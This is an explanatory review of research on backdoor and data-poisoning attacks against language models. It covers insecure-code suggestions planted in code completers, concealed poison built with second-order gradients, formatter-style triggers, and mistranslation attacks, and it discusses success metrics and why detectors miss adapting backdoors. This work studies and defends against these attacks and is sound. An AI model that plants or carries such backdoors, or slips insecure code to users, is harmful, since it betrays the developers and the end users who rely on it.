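# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on causal language models, machine translation and federated learning

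## Poisoned training data, backdoors and the ways to measure them

A language model learns from text that strangers wrote. Someone who controls a small part of that text can alter it so that the model behaves a certain way only when a particular word or phrase appears. Security researchers call the tampering *data poisoning* and the hidden behavior a *backdoor*. They first planted backdoors in image classifiers, and since about 2020 they have planted them in programs that complete code, write prose, translate sentences and suggest the next word on a phone.

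In most of these experiments, the attacker uses a *fixed-output attack*, choosing the output in advance, such as one insecure setting in a line of code or one wrong word in a translation. In *sentiment or stance manipulation*, the attacker wants the model to praise or disparage a chosen subject in words that vary with the context, while still summarising or answering as usual. Without knowing how these models learn and what the published numbers measure, it is hard to judge whether the two differ as much as some researchers have claimed.

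### How the models learn, and from whose text

A *causal language model* writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far; software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training rests on the same prediction. At each position in a real text, the training program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adds up a penalty, the loss:

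$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, \dots, x_1; \theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ represents the model's weights. The penalty at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total penalty and repeats this over the whole collection. No term in the formula depends on who wrote the text or why.

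Developers usually pre-train a model on a huge general collection of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller one for a particular job. The pre-training text comes largely from the public web, and there is too much of it for anyone to read. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, following the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Code-completion models learn from thousands of open-source repositories, whose owners can change the files at will. Fine-tuning data often come from contractors or from users' clicks, such as spam flags. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, pointed out that in many such settings nobody inspects the data.

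A translation model learns from sentences paired with their translations in another language. The loss has the same form, except that each prediction also depends on the whole source sentence. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) uses a German–English dataset with 4.5 million training pairs for its translation tests. Developers take many such pairs from bilingual websites, which exposes the pairs to the same outsiders.

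In *federated learning*, each participant's device computes an update to a shared model from its own data and sends only the update to a server. The server averages the updates it receives and doesn't have access to the data behind them.

### Poison, triggers and who has to type them

In data poisoning, the attacker only adds or alters training examples. In *model poisoning*, the attacker changes the weights directly or submits a manipulated update to a federated server. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) tested both attacks on the same kind of program, adding crafted files to the training collection in one case and using them to fine-tune the finished model in the other. Model poisoning requires more access, but such access exists because weights pass through cloud servers and plug-in makers. Schuster and colleagues also noted that developers typically do not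 track the history of weight files as they do with code. In federated learning, participants already have the access they need because they send updates as part of training.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example of a backdoor. Khilar fine-tuned small open models to answer questions such as what the capital of Peru is, and to answer correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put a short, odd phrase before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. The finished model repeats the user's mistake when this phrase, called the *trigger*, is present and corrects it otherwise. Finding the trigger by trial and error is nearly hopeless, because it can be several tokens long and the vocabulary has about fifty thousand tokens.

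An attacker who uses an odd phrase as a trigger must somehow get it into the input. A *natural trigger* is a name or expression that ordinary users already type, so the attacker doesn't have to insert it. Wallace and colleagues describe a company that runs a sentiment classifier over tweets about a phone. If the phone's name is the trigger, the company's own customers set off the backdoor when they tweet about it.

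Here "backdoor" includes attacks with natural triggers, which official terminology does not yet fully cover. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write that backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data, and their glossary adds that a trigger must be rare in normal use to be effective. Neither condition holds when the trigger is a well-known product name. Wallace and colleagues had already shown an attack without control of test inputs in 2020, as had Schuster and colleagues, whose triggers are places in a program where any developer has to choose a security setting.

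Test-time attacks do not change the model. The attacker alters an input until a model trained without tampering gets it wrong (an *adversarial example*), or words a request so that the model drops its restrictions (a *jailbreak*). These attacks affect only inputs that the attacker can alter, and the attacker has to search for wording that works, which is often ungrammatical. A poisoner chooses the wording first and trains the model to be vulnerable to it, so anyone's input that contains it can trigger the weakness.

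### Two objectives in one training run

The attacker wants the planted behaviour on triggered inputs and ordinary behaviour on all others, since an owner who sees the model get worse will look for the reason. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the two goals as a sum:

$$\theta_p = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),\, y) + \mathcal{L}(f(x^*;\theta),\, y_b)\big]$$

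The first term is the loss on a clean input $x$ with its proper output $y$. The second is the loss on an input $x^*$ that contains the trigger, with the attacker's desired output $y_b$. The weights $\theta_p$ minimise the sum. A data poisoner doesn't need to implement this formula, because the victim minimises an ordinary loss over a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, which supplies both terms. A model poisoner, who runs the training, can also choose how much each term counts.

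Souly and colleagues also measure what they call near-trigger accuracy, the model's ability to behave normally when a phrase resembles the trigger but doesn't match it. A backdoor that fails this check can be activated by accident, which makes it easier to discover.

### The measures, with small examples

*Attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If 200 test sentences contain the trigger and 150 of the outputs show the behaviour, the rate is 75%. *Clean performance* is how well the model performs on inputs without the trigger. In Khilar's example, a working backdoor has a success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88.

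The *poisoning budget* is the amount of training data that the attacker controls. It can be given as a count or as a share, and the same count is a smaller share of a larger training set. The standard attack in Souly and colleagues' experiments used 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in total. That is 0.0035% of the training tokens of a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of those of the 13-billion-parameter one. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives its budgets as shares of tokens, from 0.001% to 0.1%. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. A budget can also be given as a share of examples, regardless of their length. For instance, 50 planted sentences among the 67,439 in one of Wallace and colleagues' training sets are about 0.07% of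 the examples.

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the training loss per token. Suppose a model gave four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Low perplexity on ordinary text is a sign of good clean performance. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's text generator scored 26.3 before their attack and 26.6 after it on inputs without the trigger. Souly and colleagues instead planted gibberish as the backdoor behaviour, so they counted the attack as successful when the perplexity of the model's output rose by more than 50.

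*BLEU* scores a translation by comparing its runs of one to four words with those in a human reference. For each length, it computes the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "the clinic opens at nine on Monday" and the output is "the clinic closes at nine on Monday". Six of seven single words match, as do four of six pairs, two of five triples and one of four runs of four, for a score of 49 out of 100. The correct rendering "on Mondays the clinic is open from nine" shares no triple with the reference and, on the plain formula, scores 0. Over thousands of sentences these scoring errors average out, and BLEU is a usable guide to general quality. But a single wrong word in a handful of sentences barely changes the score, so a steady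 BLEU score is evidence that the attack did no broad damage but almost no evidence about whether it planted a mistranslation.

*ROUGE* similarly scores summaries, balancing the share of the output's words found in the reference against the share of the reference's words found in the output. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest matching sequence. Suppose the reference is "the company closed two factories as profit rose". The summary "profit rose as the company thrived" shares five of its six words with the reference's eight, so its ROUGE-1 score is $2 \times 5 / (6 + 8)$, or 71 out of 100. "The company closed two factories abruptly" also shares five of its six words and gets the same score, although only the first summary flatters the company.

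### One correct output, or many

Those two summaries have the same score because both are passable accounts of the same article, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov build on this fact. A classifier has one right answer for each input. If a film's title is the trigger and the model labels a negative review of that film positive, the label is wrong, and the attacker's two objectives conflict on every input where the planted label differs from the true one. For summaries and other free text, many outputs are acceptable, and an attacker can favor some of them over others. The output can then do its job and also serve the attacker, without giving a wrong answer that a checker could catch.

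Researchers disagree about how much freedom translation leaves a model in its output. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov list it among the tasks without a single correct output. Wallace and colleagues found it much harder to poison than their other tasks, and suggested this was because the mapping from source sentence to translation is close to one-to-one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own figures slightly support the second view. When the trigger was present and the attack steered the output's sentiment, their summarisation model's ROUGE-1 fell from 41.7 to 40.2, while BLEU for German–English translation fell from 39.4 to 32.1. However, the two scores are on different scales, and the translation experiments used a cruder method of inserting the trigger into the training data, so the gap may exaggerate how constrained translation is.

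### Why success rates do not line up

"Success" names a different event in almost every study:

| Study | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | The insecure suggestion ranks first, or among the top five; they also report the probability that the model gives it |
| Wallace and colleagues, classifier | A negative sentence with the trigger gets the label "positive" |
| Wallace and colleagues, text generator | A human reader judges the generated text negative |
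| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | Perplexity of the output rises by more than 50 |
| Souly and colleagues, language switch | The output changes from English to German |
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | A separate classifier gives the output the attacker's chosen label |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | The model prefers the favoured one of two named entities |

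Baseline rates also differ. A clean model almost never switches into German unprompted, so nearly all of a 60% rate there is due to the attack. By contrast, the classifier labelled 41.2% of summaries from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's clean summariser as positive, and the attack raised this to 65.3%. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a clean model of 65 million parameters preferred the favoured entity in 55.3% of cases, and the heaviest poisoning raised this to 73.9%, a gain of only 18.6 points.

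Subtracting the baseline does not make the rates comparable either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must measure its own quantity well. The paper gives the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Adding patients would not make that comparison valid. The paper is about jailbreaks, and a footnote excludes attacks through weights or fine-tuning because they need a different set-up, but the reasoning applies to them too. Ranking a planted German sentence against a shift towards cheerful summaries fails the first condition because the two rates do not estimate a common quantity.

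The second condition causes problems even within a single study. Sentiment classifiers make mistakes, and some articles are so grim that no faithful summary could be positive, so the maximum success rate of an attack that aims for positive summaries is below 100%. Samples are also often small. If 20 of 100 generated texts show the behaviour, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. Comparisons are safest within one study that holds the trigger, test prompts and criterion fixed, as Souly and colleagues did when they compared models of different sizes.

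### The claim of 2021

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov introduced *model spinning*, which slants a model's outputs towards a chosen sentiment. They distinguished it from earlier backdoor attacks on causal language models, which they said "output a fixed text or label chosen by the adversary without preserving context", and from attacks on translation models, which they said "replace specific words with incorrect translations".

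The sentence about causal models cites Schuster and colleagues on code completion, Wallace and colleagues on concealed poison, and Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2020), whose *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* includes a next-word model. The citations for translation are Wallace and colleagues again and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), *Putting Words into the System's Mouth*. All four papers tested models far smaller than those that Souly and colleagues poisoned in 2025, so their success rates are only of historical interest, but readers can still use the papers to check whether the description was accurate.

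Under this description, the attacker chooses the output in advance, and the output does not depend on the surrounding text. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add elsewhere in the paper that the backdoored model's output always contradicts the original model's when the trigger is present. An attack can meet one of these conditions without meeting another.

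## A code completer taught to suggest insecure code

A code completer in a programmer's editor suggests a short ranked list of ways to continue the current line. In 2020, Schuster and colleagues tampered with two code completers so that insecure suggestions rose to the top of the list. The success rates are out of date, but the attack's design still matters because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described it, only half accurately, as planting fixed text without preserving context.

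### The completers and the insecure options

Schuster and colleagues trained both completers on 2,800 popular Python repositories from GitHub. One was GPT-2, a causal language model with over 100 million parameters that processes code as plain text. The other followed Pythia, a design Microsoft had used in Visual Studio, which processes a program as a tree of its parts and predicts only attributes, the names that follow a dot, as in `os.listdir`. On clean code, the programmer's actual choice was among GPT-2's top five suggestions 92.7% of the time and among Pythia's 88.5%.

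The attacker picks one of three insecure options. The first is ECB, a mode that encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks produce identical output and an eavesdropper can see the repetition. The second is SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections that has known attacks that can steal web credentials. The third is a low iteration count in password-based encryption, which hashes a password repeatedly to slow down guessing. The recommended minimum is 1,000 rounds, and using far fewer makes guessing much faster.

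All three are legal Python, and a program that uses them runs normally. Programmers also choose them without an attacker's help. SSLv3 is particularly easy to miss because the safe and most common setting is confusingly named SSLv23, even though it excludes SSLv3.

### Planting the suggestion

The trigger is any place where a programmer has to make one of these choices. For a general attack, Schuster and colleagues took 800 ordinary files and added a line to each that made the insecure choice. When the insecure option was an attribute, they usually added more files that used the same module normally, to keep the model accurate on the module's other functions. They trained completers from scratch for data poisoning and fine-tuned already trained ones for model poisoning.

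The attack can also target a single repository. Files in one project often share text near the top, such as an unusual import or a line naming the author, and a completer reads this text before it reaches the choice between secure and insecure options. Poisoned files with the shared text contained the insecure option, and matching files without it contained a secure one. In half of the repositories examined, three such features were enough to cover more than half of the files.

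### How far the confidence moved

Before the suggestions were ranked, a static analyser (a program that inspects code without running it) removed any that could not be valid at that point in the code. A suggestion's *confidence* is its share of the remaining probability. The table shows GPT-2's average confidence in the insecure option before and after each attack.

| Route | Insecure option | General attack | Targeted attack, in the target's files | Targeted attack, in other files |
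|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning | ECB | 7.8% → 100.0% | 8.4% → 73.1% | 7.7% → 0.3% |
| Model poisoning | SSLv3 | 21.4% → 91.5% | 20.7% → 67.7% | 21.5% → 1.4% |
| Model poisoning | Low iteration count | 8.0% → 100.0% | 8.2% → 70.1% | 8.0% → 0.2% |
| Data poisoning | ECB | 7.8% → 88.2% | 7.4% → 48.7% | 8.0% → 32.0% |
| Data poisoning | SSLv3 | 21.4% → 60.9% | 22.2% → 42.2% | 21.7% → 29.1% |
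| Data poisoning | Low iteration count | 8.0% → 24.5% | 8.2% → 39.8% | 8.0% → 36.8% |

On code outside the target, targeted model poisoning made GPT-2 less confident in the insecure option than the clean model was. Someone who tested the poisoned completer on their own non-targeted code would still find ECB among the top five suggestions.

Data poisoning was much less precise. Confidence in the low iteration count rose almost as much in other people's files as in the target's, so the targeting mostly failed. In the general data-poisoning attack, GPT-2's confidence in the low count averaged only 24.5%, but the low count was still its top suggestion in 77.4% of files.

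The attacks worked less consistently on Pythia. General model poisoning made SSLv3 the top suggestion in 92.7% of files but ECB in only 0.1%. Clean performance barely changed in either model, with top-five accuracy falling by at most two points after model poisoning and not at all after data poisoning.

Most of these figures come from files into which the researchers had inserted the security-sensitive line at a random place. They also attacked three real projects whose code already contained such a line. In a small remote-access program, the clean GPT-2 gave the sensible encryption mode, CBC, 91.7% and ECB 3.8%. After a targeted attack, it gave ECB 100.0%. In a library for web interfaces, SSLv3 rose from 6.0% to 98.2%. For these case studies, the researchers checked other people's code using only four files for each kind of choice. They also took the targeting features from the same files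 they tested, so applying the results to a project's future files assumes that those files will resemble its present ones. The experiments measured only the ranked list of suggestions, not whether programmers would accept them.

### The defences of 2020

Two of the defences look for traces of poisoned training files in the model's internal activations. *Activation clustering* sorts the activations into two groups and treats one group as poisoned, while the *spectral signature* method flags files whose activations are outliers along the main direction of variation. Schuster and colleagues gave both methods a big advantage by supplying examples of the attacker's own poison. Clustering still flagged between 33.6% and 87.5% of the clean files as poisoned. Spectral signatures flagged between 17.8% and 89.8%, and in one test found only 39% of the poisoned files. A developer who used either method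 would have to discard much of the legitimate training data.

*Fine-pruning* worked better. It removes the least active hidden units and then retrains the model on clean data. On GPT-2, it cut the rate at which ECB came first from 100% to 0%. On Pythia, SSLv3 still came first in 37.7% of files when fine-pruning followed the general model-poisoning attack. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 points on GPT-2 and 6.9 on Pythia, more than the attacks themselves had.

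### A fixed choice that fits its place

The attacker chooses ECB encryption mode before training, and the poisoned completer suggests it in every triggered file.

The attack does seem to preserve context, however, because ECB is an encryption mode and appears where the programmer needs one. The static analyser guarantees part of this fit, since it would have removed an invalid option anyway. But clean GPT-2 already had ECB among its top five suggestions in every test file, so the attack promoted an option that the model already ranked highly. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave contradicting the clean model's output as another mark of earlier backdoors. The poisoned output usually does this, but not always, since clean GPT-2 already ranked SSLv3 first in 2.2% of files. Schuster and colleagues also built a milder version that kept confidence in the insecure option around 50%, which is closer to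 a bias than to a fixed reply.

A program that uses ECB does its job and also serves the attacker, as does a summary that flatters a company. The attack differs from model spinning mainly in how much the attacker has to specify. Schuster and colleagues' attacker needs new poison for each insecure option and teaches the model nothing about insecurity in general. In model spinning, the attacker chooses a quality, such as positive sentiment, and leaves the wording to the model. An experiment from 2026 shows that code attacks can also be built this way.

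### The same attack on newer code models

Researchers still use the 2020 attack as a baseline, under the name SIMPLE. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) ran it on CodeGen, an open family of code models that was by then a few years old. They fine-tuned on 80,000 clean Python files plus 20 poisoned ones (about 0.025%). On triggered prompts, the model produced the planted code 52% of the time for unsafe web-page templates, 89% for web requests that skip certificate checks, and 85% for servers that accept connections on every network interface.

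These rates do not carry over directly to Schuster and colleagues' 2020 design, because the trigger here was a particular comment line, while theirs was the choice itself, which any programmer might face. The small number of files does agree with what Souly and colleagues found in pre-training, though they did not plant insecure code. In their experiments, models of very different sizes needed about the same number of poisoned documents.

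Gao and colleagues built a tool that traces a bad completion back to the training files behind it. A language model describes the flaw in the completion, a search finds the 500 most similar training files, and the language model checks each of them for the same flaw. For SIMPLE, the tool missed about 1% of the poisoned files. In the template case it also flagged 40 clean files, twice the number of poisoned ones, but losing 40 files out of 80,000 hardly matters. Removing the flagged files cut the attack success rate to 3% or less. The tool helps only after someone has noticed and reported a bad suggestion.

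Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, applied SIMPLE and three successors to newer open models: CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. They poisoned 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data. Some of the attacks used an explicit trigger, while in others the surrounding code alone set off the behaviour, as in 2020. Their scanner gives a model ordinary prompts, each followed by one candidate token, and looks for an insecure structure that keeps recurring in the continuations. When the researchers supplied the right first token, the scanner recovered the planted code from 82 of 84 poisoned 7-billion-parameter models. Nearly all of these models had therefore learned the planted code, but the result does not show how often they would start writing it without being given that token.

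The tests compare the scanner with BAIT, a detector for general language models that assumes a backdoored model will repeat the same string whatever the prompt. Even with the right first token, BAIT recovered the planted code from only 36 of the 84 models. File names and variable names vary from one poisoned completion to the next, so the strings don't match, while harmless code contains many standard phrases that do. Yan and colleagues call the planted code "syntactically valid and contextually appropriate". BAIT's failures are good evidence against the 2021 description, because they result from the planted code adapting to its surroundings.

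Disguised insecure code has also become easier to catch. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) presents an attack that rewrites insecure code so that checking tools miss it. Yan and colleagues used the same method to build a test set of samples designed to get past GPT-4. When asked simply to look for flaws, GPT-4 found 12% of the samples and GPT-5 mini found 94.67%.

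### Planting a weakness instead of a line

Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used the largest models of these studies in *Poison with Style*. They mainly attacked Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, which they considered the best open code model as of May 2025, and repeated the attack on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant, which is model poisoning. The trigger is the layout of the user's code. Many programmers run an automatic formatter, and the poisoned model writes vulnerable code when the file follows one particular formatter's style and secure code otherwise.

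The model writes a whole function to suit the file instead of reproducing a particular planted line. The attack succeeds if CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, finds the chosen type of weakness in that function. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with the 32-billion-parameter model. The first three columns cover real scripts where the weakness could occur, and the last covers 1,000 real scripts picked at random.

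| Weakness | Clean model, trigger style | Poisoned model, trigger style | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger style, random scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input validation | 3.4% | 90.9% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the intended folder) | 3.5% | 64.8% | 5.4% | 29.8% |
| Command injection | 0.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.3% | 95.2% | 9.5% | 83.2% |
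| SQL injection | 4.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The drop in the last column is expected if the output depends on context, since a script that never queries a database gives the model little chance to write an SQL injection. A fixed trigger phrase, like those used in the "Sleeper Agents" paper, did worse on most of these tests.

Tran and colleagues report in their abstract that the model trained to neglect input validation lost less than 5% on two standard coding benchmarks, but their results show larger drops, from 85.4 to 80.0 on HumanEval and from 90.5 to 83.6 on MBPP. The model poisoned for SQL injection lost 11.6 points on HumanEval. Schuster and colleagues' general attacks reduced clean performance far less, although they required much less of the model.

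Two of the defences that Tran and colleagues tried made little difference. Telling the model in the prompt to avoid the weakness left the success rates almost unchanged. Further training on 8,000 secure scripts, which they tested on a smaller 7-billion-parameter model, lowered the success rate for SQL injection from 72.4% to 60.2% but did not lower it for input validation.

Tran and colleagues criticise the 2020 backdoor for activating whenever a programmer used an encryption function. The criticism is fair for the general attack but overlooks the targeted one, which Schuster and colleagues built to avoid this problem. Both papers rely on triggers that programmers type themselves.

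Attackers may not need access to the training files or the weights, because some coding assistants learn from what their users accept, reject or correct. Using a test system they built from open components, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) showed in *FDI* that fake users could plant insecure completions through this feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) used poisoned user feedback to teach a model to prefer web requests that skip the certificate check. In tests with one secure and one insecure answer, the model's rate of choosing the insecure one rose to 53%, while its score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 70%. Random choice would give 50%, so the attack weakened the model's preference for secure code but did not make it choose the insecure answer every time.

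## Poison that never names its trigger: the iPhone and iced coffee experiments

Most attacks on code completers put the insecure line itself in the training files, so a developer who sees ECB suggested too often can search the files for ECB and inspect the matches. In 2020, Wallace and colleagues tried to make poison that such a search would miss. They wanted a phrase such as "James Bond" to trigger the planted behaviour even though no poisoned example contained any part of the phrase.

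The experiments targeted a sentiment classifier, a causal language model and a German–English translator. Each compared *concealed* poison, which avoids the trigger phrase, with *open* poison, which contains it. The success rates are historical, but the 2021 claim covers these experiments twice, under causal models and under translators.

### Training inside a search

Open poison takes no mathematics. The attacker writes hostile sentences about a film, labels them positive and adds them to the training set. Concealed poison is harder, because the attacker has to work out in advance what an unrelated-looking sentence will do to a model that trains on it. Wallace and colleagues wrote this as two nested problems. In the inner problem, the victim trains on the clean data and the poison together:

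$$\theta^{*}(D_{\text{poison}}) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}};\, \theta)$$

In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the poison that makes the trained model behave as the attacker wants:

$$\min_{D_{\text{poison}}}\; L_{\text{adv}}\big(D_{\text{adv}};\, \theta^{*}(D_{\text{poison}})\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{adv}}$ is a set of examples that the attacker writes, each with the trigger and the desired wrong output. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on that output, so the loss falls as the model gives it a higher probability. With concealed poison, the attacker uses these examples only to score candidate poison and never puts them in the victim's training data.

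An exact solution would mean training a model to the end for every candidate, and again after every changed word. Wallace and colleagues replaced the whole inner loop with one step of gradient descent, where $\eta$ is the learning rate:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}};\, \theta_t)$$

They then calculated how changing the poison would change $L_{\text{adv}}$ at the new weights. The poison affects the new weights only through a gradient, so this calculation takes the gradient of a gradient, which they call a second-order gradient.

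Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so the search replaces one token at a time. It starts from a sentence that contains the trigger, uses the gradient to shortlist 50 replacements for a token, tries them all and keeps the one that gives the lowest $L_{\text{adv}}$. The search continues until no trigger tokens remain.

A single training step only roughly approximates a full training run. The attacker also doesn't know the victim's weights, or which other examples will share a batch with the poison. Wallace and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over many random batches and several clean models, trained from different random seeds and stopped at different points. They tested the finished poison on newly trained models with the same architecture as those used in the search. They think an attacker can usually guess the architecture, but concede that the attacker would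 also need some knowledge of the victim's dataset.

### Why shared words are unnecessary

Training on a text can change how a model classifies a phrase that the text doesn't contain. Suppose a toy classifier turns each text into a vector $x$ of two numbers and labels the text positive when its score, $w \cdot x$, is above zero, where $w$ holds the classifier's only weights. A training step on a text labelled positive adds a small multiple of that text's vector to $w$. If the poison is labelled positive and has the vector (2, 1), and the multiple is 0.1, $w$ changes by (0.2, 0.1). The score of a sentence about James Bond with the vector (1, 2) then rises by 0.4, which could take it from −0.3 to 0.1 and change the sentence's label from negative to positive. The score of a sentence about something else, with the vector (1, −2), changes by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

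The poison and the James Bond sentence don't need a word in common as long as they push the weights in similar directions. The same holds for a large network over one small step, where the poison changes the attacker's loss by approximately

$$-\eta\; \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{adv}}(D_{\text{adv}};\theta_t) \cdot \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(D_{\text{poison}};\theta_t)$$

This dot product is large when training on the poison would move the weights much as training on the attacker's own examples would.

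In the toy example, similar directions mean similar vectors, and some attacks on image classifiers work that way, with the model representing the poison and the target almost identically. To check whether this explained their results, Wallace and colleagues plotted the classifier's internal representations of 700 ordinary training examples, 10 poisoned ones and 20 test sentences about James Bond. In a model without poisoning, many of the poisoned examples lay farther from the James Bond sentences than ordinary examples did, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. Ten points on a two-dimensional plot are too few to show what else is involved.

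In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) hid the output as well as the trigger. Their method was defensive and aimed to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained a model on it. The owner invents a secret prompt and response, both meaningless strings of tokens, and puts neither in the data. Instead, the owner adds texts whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of the secret pair.

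Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on a 360-million-parameter model trained from scratch, with 0.003% of its training tokens poisoned. They used four secrets, each with a one-token response, and checked whether the response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, all four would be there by chance about three times in 100 trillion, which is close to the lowest probability they report in this comparison. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. They also tried planting texts in which pieces of the prompt and the response appeared together. This worked far less well, so the effect does not come from words occurring side by side. Inserting the whole secret openly worked best.

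Reaching the top 20 is a much weaker result than making the model write the secret. The owner must also know the victim's architecture and tokenizer. Because the secret response is fixed in advance, this is a fixed-output attack and gives no evidence about slanted text.

### Film reviews that turn positive

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model with 125 million parameters, to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. They chose three triggers: the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die", the name of a research conference, and "this talentless actor", an insult that should be hard to turn into a sign of praise. For each trigger, they took 100 negative sentences from the validation set and replaced the main noun phrase with the trigger. The attack succeeded on a sentence if the model labelled it positive.

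With 50 open examples, the attack succeeded on all 100 sentences for all three triggers. With 50 concealed examples, the success rate varied by trigger and was 49% on the James Bond sentences, with a range of about 39% to 59% from sampling error alone. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 points, from 94.8% to 94.7%, so a developer who watched only this score would not notice the attack.

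Concealment halved the attack's success and left many of the poison examples as garbled sentences that no reader would mistake for a film review. A search for the trigger would miss them, but a person reading the data might notice them.

### Complaints about the iPhone

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a causal language model, pre-trained on Wikipedia articles, on about 50,000 Reddit comments so that it learned to write the next comment in a thread. The attacker wanted the model to write something negative after the trigger "Apple iPhone." To score the candidate poison, they wrote 100 harsh statements about the phone and computed the loss on every token in them except the trigger.

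They then gave the trained model only the words "Apple iPhone", generated 100 continuations and judged by hand how many were negative. Making the model write negative text was harder than flipping a classifier's label, and took at least 50 examples even when the poison named the trigger. With 150 concealed examples, which made up about 0.3% of the comments, nearly 20% of the continuations were negative.

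The generator may have needed more poison than the classifier because the tone of a paragraph depends on many tokens, and at each one the poison competes with everything the model learned from Wikipedia and Reddit. The classifier makes only one decision per sentence, which a small change in its score can flip. Wallace and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The concealed poison was much more readable here than in the film experiment. In the examples Wallace and colleagues print, the search had replaced the company and product names with others, but the sentences were still complaints about phones. The backdoor may therefore not have been specific to the iPhone. A model trained on many complaints about phones might write negatively about phones in general, and the paper does not report what the poisoned model wrote about other brands. If it was negative about those too, the attack changed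 how the model wrote about a whole product category, and "Apple iPhone" was only one of the inputs that revealed the change.

### Iced coffee, hot coffee

For translation, Wallace and colleagues trained a model from scratch on 160,239 German–English sentence pairs and tried to make it translate *Eiskaffee*, the German word for iced coffee, as "hot coffee". In a second test, they tried to make it translate the German for "beef burger" as "fish burger". They wrote 36 varied German sentences containing the trigger and counted a success only if the exact wrong phrase appeared in the English translation.

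They also had to relax their rule about shared words. Concealed examples could contain "coffee" and "burger", but not "iced", "hot", "beef" or "fish". A defender who searched the English side for "hot coffee" would find none of the poison, but a search for "coffee" could find much of it.

| Experiment | Clean training examples | Open poison | Concealed poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, "James Bond: No Time to Die" | 67,439 | 100% with 50 examples | 49% with 50 examples |
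| Text generator, "Apple iPhone" | About 50,000 | Negative text appears only from 50 examples upwards | Nearly 20% with 150 examples |
| Translator, "iced coffee" | 160,239 | 100% with more than 30 examples | Over 40% with 150 examples |

Wallace and colleagues call translation much more challenging than the other two tasks, but this is not obvious from the table. Open poison worked on the translator with fewer examples than the generator needed to show any effect. The translator's concealed rate of over 40% is also higher than the generator's, although it comes from at least 15 successes in 36 sentences, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 58%. The two rates are also hard to compare because the translator's counts an exact phrase, while the generator's depends on a reader's impression.

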